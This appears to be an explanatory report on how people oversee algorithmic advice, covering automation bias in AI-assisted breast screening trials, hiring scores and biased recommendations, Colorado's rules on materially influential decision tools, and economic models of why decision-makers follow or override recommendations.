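Researchers can count both the cancers radiologists miss and their false alarms, because a woman whose breast cancer is missed usually gets a diagnosis later. They can't count both kinds of mistake in ICE detention decisions, because nobody can find out whether a detained person would have fled. In small experiments, wrong AI advice misled even very experienced radiologists, but in screening programmes with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who had AI found more cancers than those who did not.

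### How radiologists read a screening mammogram

Breast screening programmes X-ray women who have no symptoms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German programme. A radiographer takes two images of each breast, and two radiologists read them independently. If either finds the images suspicious, both discuss them with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, where they decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. British centres have a similar step called arbitration. Of every 1,000 women in the German study, radiologists recalled about 42, of whom about 10 had a biopsy and 6 turned out to have cancer.

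Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening finds, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it does not recall. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a clear screen and the next scheduled screen. Some were visible on the earlier images and others grew afterwards, so not every interval cancer is a radiologist's mistake.

Many radiologists record their conclusions using the categories of the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). Category 0 means the radiologist needs more images, 1 means there is nothing to report, and 2 means the finding is harmless. Category 3 is a probably harmless finding that needs an early follow-up, 4 is a suspicious finding that usually calls for a biopsy, 5 is a finding very likely to be cancer, and 6 is a cancer already confirmed by biopsy. Rating a 2 as a 4 can send a healthy woman for a biopsy, while rating a 1 as a 2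 does not affect her care.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of using AI. As decision support, it marks suspicious areas or suggests a score while the radiologist reads. As a second reader, it replaces one of the two radiologists, and people arbitrate if it disagrees with the other radiologist. As triage, it sorts examinations by risk so that radiologists can spend more time on the riskier ones. Some programmes combine these uses.

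### Experiments with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how AI systems influence radiologists at every level of experience. The news site Inside Precision Medicine calls it the first direct test of this influence. 27 radiologists gave BI-RADS ratings to 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI but that the researchers had chosen. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

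| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, the inexperienced radiologists rejected nearly six of the 28 right suggestions and corrected two or three of the 12 wrong ones, and so got about 25 of the 40 ratings right. Accepting every suggestion would have given them 28. The very experienced radiologists also got about 28 right on average, because they corrected about as many wrong suggestions as they rejected right ones.

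These figures compare mammograms that had correct AI suggestions with those that had wrong ones, not readings with and without AI. If some of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were hard to rate anyway, the advice caused only part of the drop. An error of one category may also make no difference to the patient. But inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than the other groups to follow suggestions that were too high, and in practice such errors can lead to needless tests.

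The radiologist Filippo Pesapane led a 2026 experiment that also tested whether explanations help. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 examinations three times, at least a month apart. They read first without AI, then with its recommendations, and finally with recommendations and heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output. Half of the examinations showed cancer. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category.

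| Response to an altered recommendation | AI alone | AI with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it after seeing it first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Changed a correct rating to match it | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The researchers called only the first response automation bias, but the second is clearer evidence of it because these radiologists had already given the right answer. Rating the case before seeing the advice made little difference here. With AI alone, the two least experienced radiologists showed the first response in 41.7% of cases and the two most experienced in 30.0%, but groups of two are too small to show much about experience in general.

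Heatmaps seemed to halve both errors, but the session with heatmaps always came last, so the radiologists may have improved through practice or grown warier of the AI. The planted errors may also have been easier to spot with a heatmap than real ones would be. A model's heatmap usually fits its real mistakes, but if these heatmaps came from the model's original output, a radiologist might have seen a recommendation of "suspicious" beside a map that highlighted nothing in particular. Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap shows where the model found something but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

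On the unaltered cases, where the AI's advice was genuine, the radiologists' accuracy rose from 86.2% without AI to 90.1% with AI and heatmaps. The same radiologists did worse when the advice was false.

Researchers have found similar effects in other specialties. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but misled them on hard cases.

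### When the AI's errors are real

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) included real errors made by a commercial AI system rather than invented ones. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

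When readers used the AI, their median sensitivity for the 14 cancers it missed fell from 71% to 39%, or from 10 cancers to five or six. Skitka would call these errors of omission. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer fixations (pauses of the gaze) on these cases, 0.44 a second instead of 0.47. That fits with less careful searching, but such a small change is unlikely to explain the whole drop in sensitivity.

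When the AI raised false alarms, by contrast, readers wrongly recalled fewer women with AI than without it. Specificity on those cases rose from 21% to 39%, even though the AI had marked something on every one of these mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did when the AI displayed three prompts with low scores. The low scores may have reassured readers about areas that already worried them. Radiologists can also inspect a false mark and reject it, whereas nothing prompts them to look again when the AI fails to mark a cancer.

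Another eye-tracking study, which used a commercial system's real output on a broader set of cases, found no such harm. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. Their sensitivity was 81.7% without AI and 87.2% with it, a difference that could be due to chance (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025).

### Results from screening programmes

The strongest evidence on whole programmes comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading in 2021 and 2022. In the AI-supported group, AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, with the AI's marks to help them. The German study, PRAIM, was larger but not randomised.

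| With AI compared with standard reading | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 105,934 | 461,818 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 v 5.0 | 6.7 v 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 22 v 20 (first 80,033 women) | 37.4 v 38.3 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 v 1.76 | Not in the 2025 results |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | No direct comparison |

The detection and workload figures for MASAI come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the recall figures come from *Augmentation or erosion?*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results on missed cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the true difference could plausibly be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to rule out an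 increase of 20% or more, and it did. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

The rise in sensitivity does not mean that AI prevented that many missed cancers, because sensitivity here is cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus interval cancers. Every extra cancer found raises it, even one that would never have harmed the woman. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Radiologists may have found them early, or some may have been harmless. The position paper from the European Cancer Prevention Organization favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. A fall in cancers at the next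 screening round would be stronger evidence of early detection.

In PRAIM, AI tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal". If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious examinations unsuspicious, the software displayed an alert, which Eisemann and colleagues call a safety net. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software with AI. Some used it to read the examinations tagged as normal quickly and then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the examinations read with AI differed from the start from those read without it.

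Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this with statistical weights. Before the adjustment, the AI group had more recalls than the control group (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000), and afterwards it had slightly fewer. The claim that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on the adjustment. The finding on detection is a little more secure, since the unadjusted rate was also higher with AI (6.4 against 6.0 per 1,000). PRAIM also found a larger increase in cancers confined to the milk ducts, many of which never spread, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern there. Eisemann and colleagues also estimated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, about 57% of the total, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

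England launched a trial of AI-aided breast cancer screening in November 2026 that should include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### When radiologists dismiss correct findings

Radiologists can also lose the benefit of AI by rejecting its advice. In ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 54,991 Swedish women, two radiologists and an AI system read each examination, and any examination flagged by at least one of the three went to a consensus discussion. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened to the flagged examinations.

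| Who flagged the examination | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

Radiologists recalled three times as many women flagged by one colleague as women flagged only by the AI, but found half as many cancers among them. Even when two radiologists agreed, few of the women had cancer unless the AI had flagged them too. This looks like algorithm aversion, although the selective labels problem makes it hard to be sure. The radiologists may have recalled the AI-flagged women whose images looked worrying on a second look, and there may have been few cancers among the 1,800 they did not recall. AuntMinnie's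 *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the researchers as cautioning that the signs in these images may have been less obvious to a radiologist. Counting interval cancers among the women who were not recalled would help settle the question.

Warren and colleagues took old examinations from two London centres, replaced the second reader's decision with that of a Google system, and asked 22 readers to arbitrate. They had records of which of the 45,602 women in the analysis developed cancer over the next 39 months. After arbitration, sensitivity and specificity with AI were not worse than with two human readers by more than the study's margin of five percentage points. The number of readings fell by 46%, but arbitrations rose by 53%.

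The AI or the first reader had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers before arbitration, but only 8.8% were still flagged afterwards. The arbitrators rejected 93 of the AI's correct recalls, including those for 28 interval cancers and 52 cancers found at screening three years later.

Many of those rejections were understandable. Experts had recorded the cancer's location in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those 84 the AI had marked the wrong place. It was right to flag these women, but its marks gave the arbitrators no good reason to agree. Further tests might also have found nothing in women whose cancers appeared years later. The arbitrators also faced many false alarms, and their decisions raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%, which would have spared about 3,900 women without cancer a recall. In another 24 cases, however, the AI had marked the cancer correctly and nothing else. These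 cases are the best candidates for real under-reliance.

### How AI can mislead radiologists and still help

Whether AI helps overall depends on how many cancers it misses that radiologists would have found, and how many it finds that they would have missed:

change in cancers found = (cancers radiologists would miss × share AI flags × share of those flags they accept) − (cancers radiologists would find × share AI misses × share they then overlook).

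Among 10,000 women screened without AI, as in MASAI's control group, radiologists find about 50 cancers, and about 18 interval cancers appear later. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested a commercial model on examinations from Norway's screening programme. The newest version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening and 44.5% of the interval cancers. At these rates, if the highest score counts as a flag, the AI would miss about 13 of the 68 cancers, an error rate of 19%.

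Ten of those 13 are interval cancers that the radiologists would have missed anyway, so the AI can cause them to miss only the other three. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, sensitivity on cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% to 39%, so readers missed 45% of those they would otherwise have found. At that rate, AI causes radiologists to miss about 1.5 more cancers (50 × 0.065 × 0.45). It also flags eight of the 18 interval cancers. If radiologists accept half of these flags, roughly the rate at which they accepted PRAIM's alerts, they find four more cancers.

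| Assumptions | Extra cancers found | Cancers overlooked | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.0 | 1.5 | +2.5 |
| AI misses 30% of the cancers radiologists would find | 4.0 | 6.8 | −2.8 |
| Radiologists accept only a quarter of the correct flags | 2.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 |

With the first set of assumptions, radiologists find 52 or 53 cancers instead of 50, even though a miss by the AI makes them much less likely to find the cancer themselves. With everything else unchanged, AI would do harm if it missed more than about 18% of the cancers that radiologists would have found. The third row shows that dismissing correct flags can remove most of the benefit, and something similar happened to the interval cancers at arbitration in London.

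Better models can help by misleading radiologists less often. The older version of the model tested in Norway, the one MASAI used, gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and 45.0% of the interval cancers. With those numbers, the formula gives a net gain of only about one cancer.

The calculation is only a rough guide because it combines results from different countries and kinds of test. PRAIM's acceptance rate covers all alerts, most of which did not lead to a cancer diagnosis, so the rate for alerts on real cancers could be higher or lower. The calculation also leaves out false alarms and the protection a second radiologist provides.

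### Whether planted errors exaggerate the problem

AI will mislead radiologists much less often in practice than it does in experiments that plant errors in its suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong in the main part of their experiment, and Pesapane's team altered the same share. Half of the examinations in Pesapane's study showed cancer, compared with about six in 1,000 in German screening. AuntMinnieEurope reports that Pesapane's team regards the results as a demonstration of the effect wrong advice can have, not an estimate of how often it has that effect.

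The experiments may not exaggerate how strongly radiologists respond to each error. Taib and colleagues used real errors and still found a large effect, though they deliberately chose many cases the AI had missed. A high error rate could even make radiologists more suspicious of the AI than they would be at work, where it is nearly always right and they have little reason to check it. But radiologists may also take less care in an experiment, because they know their mistakes won't harm a patient.

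In PRAIM, which took place in ordinary practice, radiologists using the AI software found 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations that the AI had tagged as normal, while those using other software found 25 in 107,164 such examinations. At the second group's rate, the first group would have found about 36, or 16 more. The tag may have led them to overlook some cancers, but the comparison is rough because the counts are small and radiologists chose which software to use. The radiologists using the AI software also recalled a slightly larger share of these women, which does not suggest careless reading.

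Even if the tag caused all 16 misses, alerts from the same system led to more cancer diagnoses (204), although the second radiologist might have caught some of those cancers without an alert. Eisemann and colleagues collected these data while the radiologists were still learning to use the software, and note that the radiologists' behaviour could change as they become familiar with it.

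## Recruiters and managers using scores for job applicants

A recruiter with 400 applications and a ranked list may open only the top 50. The rest can be rejected without anyone reading them, so she has no chance to override the ranking for those applicants. In the German screening study, by contrast, a radiologist still looked at every mammogram that the AI had tagged as normal.

### How a ranking limits what a recruiter can override

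Employers get scores from several sources. Some give applicants a test before the interview, and a model uses the answers to predict how each person would do in the job. HireVue sells AI-scored interviews and games. In its *AI Explainability Statement* (2025), the company says these let recruiters screen many candidates faster and more cheaply than traditional interviews do, but don't replace recruiters. Recruiters can also ask a general-purpose language model to summarise profiles, draft screening criteria or rank applicants. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in such models, describes these uses as increasingly common.

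Suppose an employer wants to interview 20 of 400 ranked applicants, so the ranking in effect recommends interviewing the top 20 and rejecting the other 380. The recruiter reads the top 50 applications, drops five of the top 20 and replaces them with five people ranked between 21 and 50. She has overridden 25% of the recommendations to interview. She has also overridden five of the 380 recommendations to reject, or 1.3%, but she read only 30 of those applications. Her override rate is 17% for those 30 and zero for the 350 she didn't read, which it would be however good her judgment is.

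The same limit can hide discrimination. Suppose 200 of the applicants are men and 200 are women, the two groups are equally qualified, and the ranking puts 35 men and 15 women in the top 50. If the recruiter interviews 40% of the men and 40% of the women in the top 50, she will invite 14 men and 6 women. Anyone who checks only her choices will find that she chose men and women at the same rate. The employer would have to compare the top 50 with all 400 applicants to find the disparity. Someone would also have to read a sample of the applications ranked below the top 50 to learn whether the ranking leaves out good candidates.

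### Managers who hired against a job test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied what happened when managers overrode a job test score. They used records from 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers. An early version of the paper describes 131 locations that introduced the test at different times. The researchers judged hires by how long they stayed, because turnover was expensive and new workers spent much of their time at the firm in paid training. In the early version, people hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it, so the scores contained useful information.

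The test labelled applicants green (the best prospects), yellow or red (the worst), and managers could depart from it. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired someone ahead of an applicant with a better colour. They divided the exceptions by the largest number possible with the same applicants and number of jobs. If three greens and three yellows apply for two jobs and the manager hires one of each, she has hired the yellow ahead of the two remaining greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring two yellows would have put each ahead of three greens, which makes six, the maximum. Her exception rate is therefore 2/6, or 33%. Dividing by the maximum helps to separate the hires managers choose from the ones they have to make, since a manager who gets only yellow applicants has to hire yellows and isn't overriding the test.

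Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions made hires who left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues infer that many exceptions came from bias or error. Besides the test result, a manager has private information, such as how an applicant came across in the interview. If she wants people who will stay and uses her information well, she will make an exception only when she has good reason to think the yellow applicant will outlast the green one, so her exceptions should lengthen the average stay. Managers with the best private information should therefore make the most exceptions and have the hires who stay longest, but Hoffman and colleagues found the opposite pattern.

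This finding is about averages, so a manager who makes ten exceptions may still be right about four of them, and a firm that banned exceptions would lose those four. Some apparent exceptions may not have been the manager's choice. If a workplace has a bad reputation, green applicants may turn down its offers and the people who do accept may leave quickly, which would produce many recorded exceptions and short stays even if the manager made no mistakes. The published abstract suitably allows for this by referring to managers who "appear to hire against test recommendations".

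There is also a selective labels problem, because nobody can observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. The records partly solve this because they include green applicants whom managers passed over and then hired in a later month. These applicants tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants whom managers had hired ahead of them.

A more basic objection is that managers may value things other than tenure. A manager might choose a quick worker who will leave for college in eight months over a slow one who will stay two years. Judges who depart from risk scores may likewise have aims that the scores leave out. Hoffman and colleagues checked output data for some workers and found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity. But output data don't capture everything a manager might care about, such as whether a new hire is kind to customers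 or makes the team more diverse.

Whether such an exception is a mistake depends partly on whether it is judged by the manager's aims or the firm's. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* (2016), a summary of the research, points out that managers may have poor judgment or preferences that don't match the firm's interests. For example, a manager may want to hire a friend's cousin, even if the firm then has to pay to train a replacement when the cousin leaves. For a firm that mainly wants lower turnover, the evidence favours limiting exceptions in jobs like these. The evidence is less useful for jobs in which good work is harder to define, or for tests that predict less well.

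### Choosing applicants alongside biased advice

Managers in the study by Hoffman and colleagues too often rejected a useful score, whereas participants in a University of Washington experiment accepted biased recommendations that they could have rejected. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, in which 528 people picked applicants for 16 high- and low-status occupations, choosing three of five applicants for each job. The researchers matched the main candidates' CVs for quality and indicated applicants' race through names and membership of groups such as an Asian student union.

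Participants made some choices without AI and others with recommendations that the researchers had written to look like a model's output. Some recommendations showed no racial preference. Others favoured one group, either about as strongly as real models do or much more strongly. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, people chose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured a group, people chose its members up to 90% of the time. The recommendations influenced some people even though they considered them poor or unimportant.

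The 90% figure is the highest rate the researchers found, and the design made the advice easy to follow. The main candidates were equally qualified, so the CVs gave participants no reason to reject any one recommendation. Each choice was defensible by itself, and the discrimination appeared only when the researchers combined the choices. Strictly speaking, then, this was not automation bias. People might resist more if the favoured applicant were clearly worse. But recruiters often choose among several people who could all do the job, and a biased tie-breaker can exclude a whole group without lowering the apparent quality of the interview list.

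Taking an implicit association test before choosing applicants reduced the effect somewhat. The test measures how quickly someone pairs each race with words about high or low status. Participants who took it first were up to 13% more likely to choose applicants who did not fit common stereotypes about race and status. The test may have made participants more cautious, but the advice remained just as biased, and the experiment doesn't show how long the caution would last in a recruiter who screens applicants every day.

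The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). It asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions. Some received advice from a generic AI that discriminated, and others from an AI built to be fair. The researchers also held interviews and workshops with participants and with experts on fair AI.

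Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but not nationality bias. Participants' own preferences affected their choices about as much with AI advice as without it.

In an earlier conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues reported that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases. That figure measures agreement with individual recommendations, so it isn't directly comparable to the 90% in Washington, which is the rate at which people picked members of a favoured group. Some of the agreement may also be coincidence, as it was in Dane County. An overseer who had to pick one of two similar applicants would agree with a random recommendation half the time.

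In both experiments, people did not screen out bias that was visible only across many cases. An overseer who sees one recommendation to interview Thomas and reject Amira cannot tell whether the system is biased, but someone at the firm who compares the recommendations for 500 applicants can. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends going beyond human checks of individual suggestions.

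### Recruiters and language models at work

Bias in language models that read CVs is well documented. *BiasLab* cites an earlier audit by Wilson and Caliskan in which models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of cases and never favoured names associated with Black men over those associated with white men. *BiasLab* found that models uniformly preferred AI-assisted hiring when asked about it, and warns organisations not to rely on a model's opinion when deciding whether to adopt one.

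There is much less evidence on how recruiters respond to these models in their daily work. The closest 2026 study, *Resume-ing Control*, examines how recruiters perceive and misperceive their control when they use generative AI. These perceptions are worth studying because a recruiter who believes she makes every decision may not notice that a model chose which applications she read. But perceptions are a poor measure of a model's influence, as researchers found with a hotline screener in Allegheny County.

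A study comparable to that of Hoffman and colleagues would need each applicant's rank, a record of which applications the recruiter opened, and the later performance of the people hired. It would also need some applicants from far down the list to be interviewed or hired. Otherwise, researchers could evaluate the recruiter's choices among the applicants she saw, but not the model's ranking of those placed too low for her to see.

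### Colorado's presumption that a score mattered

Employers in Colorado who use scores will have to produce evidence that a person's review was real. The state's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, including hiring. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) explains that a tool meets this standard if its output is more than a minimal factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or by constraining the choice.

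The attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, an output such as a rank, score or recommendation about a person is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided:

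- carried out "an independent review or analysis of substantial information" other than the output
- "had the time reasonably necessary" to do so
- had the authority and the subject expertise to conduct that review

Evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output also counts.

In Rule 6.3's hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it by documenting the review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer has nothing to rebut it with.

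In the drafts, the presumption also required that the output be "consistent with the outcome". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that this confused correlation with causation and penalised accurate tools, because a reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the tool would trigger the presumption. The Dane County judges' agreement with recommendations they had not seen shows that the point about causation is sound. In the adopted passages that Staney quotes, the presumption depends on whether the employer reviewed the score. This avoids treating agreement as proof of influence, but an employer whose recruiter saw the score still has to show that the recruiter would have made the same choice without it.

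The rebuttal evidence can show that someone was able to decide independently, but it is weaker proof that she did. The participants in Washington, for example, had the CVs in front of them and still followed biased advice. One option in the August proposal listed more direct proof, a judgment that the decision-maker recorded before the output was available. An employer that kept such records could show how often recruiters changed their minds after seeing a score, and in which direction.

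It is reasonable to count disagreement as evidence of independence, but independent recruiters don't necessarily have good judgment. The managers who departed most often from the job test's recommendations made the worst hires. An employer that encouraged recruiters to reject a few recommendations just to document their independence might strengthen its legal position but choose worse people.

The presumption is also hard to apply to applicants whom nobody saw. If a recruiter stops at number 50 on a ranked list, she has arguably not reviewed the score of number 300. The August proposal addressed this by including outputs that limit the options or screen what the decision-maker sees. Even without a presumption, the Act's definition covers outputs that affect a decision by constraining or ranking. The employer could hardly show that anyone independently reviewed an application that nobody opened.

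Another gap is that the law the Colorado General Assembly passed excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. The law therefore covers a language model that ranks CVs, but it may not cover one that only condenses each CV into a paragraph, even if the paragraph leaves out the job that would have earned the applicant an interview.

If the Act covers a tool, the employer must explain the tool's role to a rejected applicant within 30 days. An applicant who asks for human review should get a confirmation within 10 days and a result within 45, and AI "may not assist" in the review. For the applicant ranked 300th, this review could be the first time a person reads the application, and the job may already be filled.

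California's rules, which take effect on the same day, define the tools they cover more narrowly. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. A tool falls outside them if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If the manager in Colorado's example did the work that an employer there would have to document to rebut the presumption, her tool would probably fall outside California's rules.

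Colorado's presumption determines only whether the Act applies, not whether an employer discriminated. Staney notes that only the attorney general can enforce the Act and that employers have 60 days to correct a violation. In early December 2026, the rules were adopted but not yet final, and a court had suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

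## Models of advice when the system and the decision-maker want different things

Managers who hired against the job test's recommendations may have wanted something other than long-serving staff. Judges who rejected release recommendations may have worried more about being blamed for a crime than about detaining someone needlessly. Economists have used formal models of such disagreements to show why a judge might reasonably ignore a tool, and how advice that people follow can still make their decisions worse.

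### Two errors and a threshold

A judge has to release or detain a defendant without knowing whether he would commit misconduct. She combines the tool's score with private information from the hearing into a probability of misconduct, p. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, use c_I for the cost of detaining someone who would have caused no trouble, and c_II for the cost of releasing someone who then commits misconduct. Detention has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_I, and release has an expected cost of p × c_II. The judge should therefore detain when

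p > c_I / (c_I + c_II).

This formula produced the 10% threshold for a hotline that considers a missed child nine times as bad as a needless investigation. Two people can agree on every probability and still make different decisions. A judge who thinks a wrongful release is three times as bad as a needless detention will detain defendants whose risk is above 25%, while a designer who thinks the two are equally bad would detain only those above 50%.

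### Scores shaded to steer the judge

A designer who thinks judges are too harsh might report lower risks than the model estimates. In *Algorithmic Social Engineering*, Cowgill and Stevenson (2020) study this way of nudging decision-makers towards particular social outcomes. They argue that adjusting predictions to express a policy preference makes them less informative and can lead decision-makers to ignore them.

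Suppose 300 defendants have a 20% risk and another 300 have a 40% risk. The judge detains anyone whose risk is above 25%, and the designer wants everyone released. With accurate scores, the judge releases the first 300. If the designer labels all 600 as 20% and the judge believes it, she releases everyone. But if she knows what the designer has done, she learns nothing from the label, so she uses the average risk of 30% and detains everyone, including the 300 she would have released with accurate scores.

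Shading fewer scores would work better. If the designer gives the 20% label to only 100 of the higher-risk defendants, the 400 people with that label have an average risk of (300 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.4) / 400, or 25%. The judge will release all 400 even if she knows the rule. However, she has no reason to keep reading the scores, because they no longer benefit her. If a needless detention is a loss of 1 to her and a wrongful release is a loss of 3, her expected loss is 360 with honest scores and 420 with the shaded ones, the same as if she had no scores and detained everyone.

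In their online appendix, Cowgill and Stevenson distinguish shading from correcting biased data. If police are more likely to arrest offenders from one group, adjusting for this makes the scores more accurate, and a judge can use them whatever her preferences are. They concede that shading could work if judges did not notice it, but they expect judges to learn of it from public statements by the tool's supporters. They may overestimate how much judges would learn, since some hotline staff in Allegheny County were wrong even about which records their tool used.

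Cowgill and Stevenson's main argument does not cover penalties for rejecting advice, because these change a judge's incentives rather than her information. They also knew of no research on whether algorithmic advice changes judges' preferences.

### Recommendations that make disagreement costly

McLaughlin and Spiess study the case that Cowgill and Stevenson set aside. An official who overrides a recommendation and turns out to be wrong may face an audit, a lawsuit or bad publicity. She may also feel worse about the mistake, because people tend to dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and the recommendation gives her a reference point. McLaughlin and Spiess model both effects as an added penalty for errors made against the recommendation.

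Suppose a judge's loss is 1 from a wrongful release and 0.3 from a needless detention. Given all her information, including the tool's recommendation, she puts a defendant's risk at 20%. The expected loss is 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 from release and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 from detention, so she prefers release. Now suppose the tool has recommended detention and her loss is 50% larger when she errs against its advice. Her loss from a wrongful release is then 1.5, which raises the expected loss from release to 0.30, so she detains him even though her estimate of his risk has not changed.

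| Recommendation | Threshold formula | Judge detains above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 / (0.3 + 1) | 23.1% |
| Detain, with a 50% penalty | 0.3 / (0.3 + 1.5) | 16.7% |
| Release, with a 50% penalty | 0.45 / (0.45 + 1) | 31.0% |

If the judge's estimate is between 16.7% and 31.0%, she does whatever the tool recommends. She knows that release would be better for everyone except herself, much like the Allegheny screener who said "I have to recommend it". Her decisions can look like automation bias in the records, although she has not overlooked anything.

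The penalty is probably larger for wrongful releases because, as McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?*, nobody can observe a needless detention. The model therefore predicts that judges will find it harder to reject advice to detain than advice to release. ICE officers fit this prediction, but the judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected a much larger share of recommendations to detain than of recommendations to release.

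McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a cost that applies to every override, whether or not it proves wrong. The forms that Polish counsellors and Allegheny supervisors had to fill in imposed such a cost. In the example, a form that costs the judge 0.05 would raise the cost of release from 0.20 to 0.25, enough to make her detain the defendant. A fixed cost can also make someone follow advice they are certain is wrong. A penalty that applies only to errors cannot do this, because someone who is certain does not expect to make an error.

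### When no advice is better

Penalties make people follow advice more, but also make them fail to use private information. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the designer's expected loss never falls as the penalty grows if the designer and the decision-maker agree on how bad each error is. In some settings, giving any recommendation is worse than giving none.

Suppose the tool estimates a 25% risk for each of 100 defendants, just above the 23.1% threshold for detention. At the hearing, the judge learns that 50 of them have a risk of 20% and the other 50 have a risk of 30%. If the tool makes no recommendation, she releases the first 50 and detains the rest, for a total expected loss of 20.5 (10 from the releases and 10.5 from the detentions). If it recommends detention and she faces the 50% penalty, she detains all 100, and the expected loss rises to 22.5.

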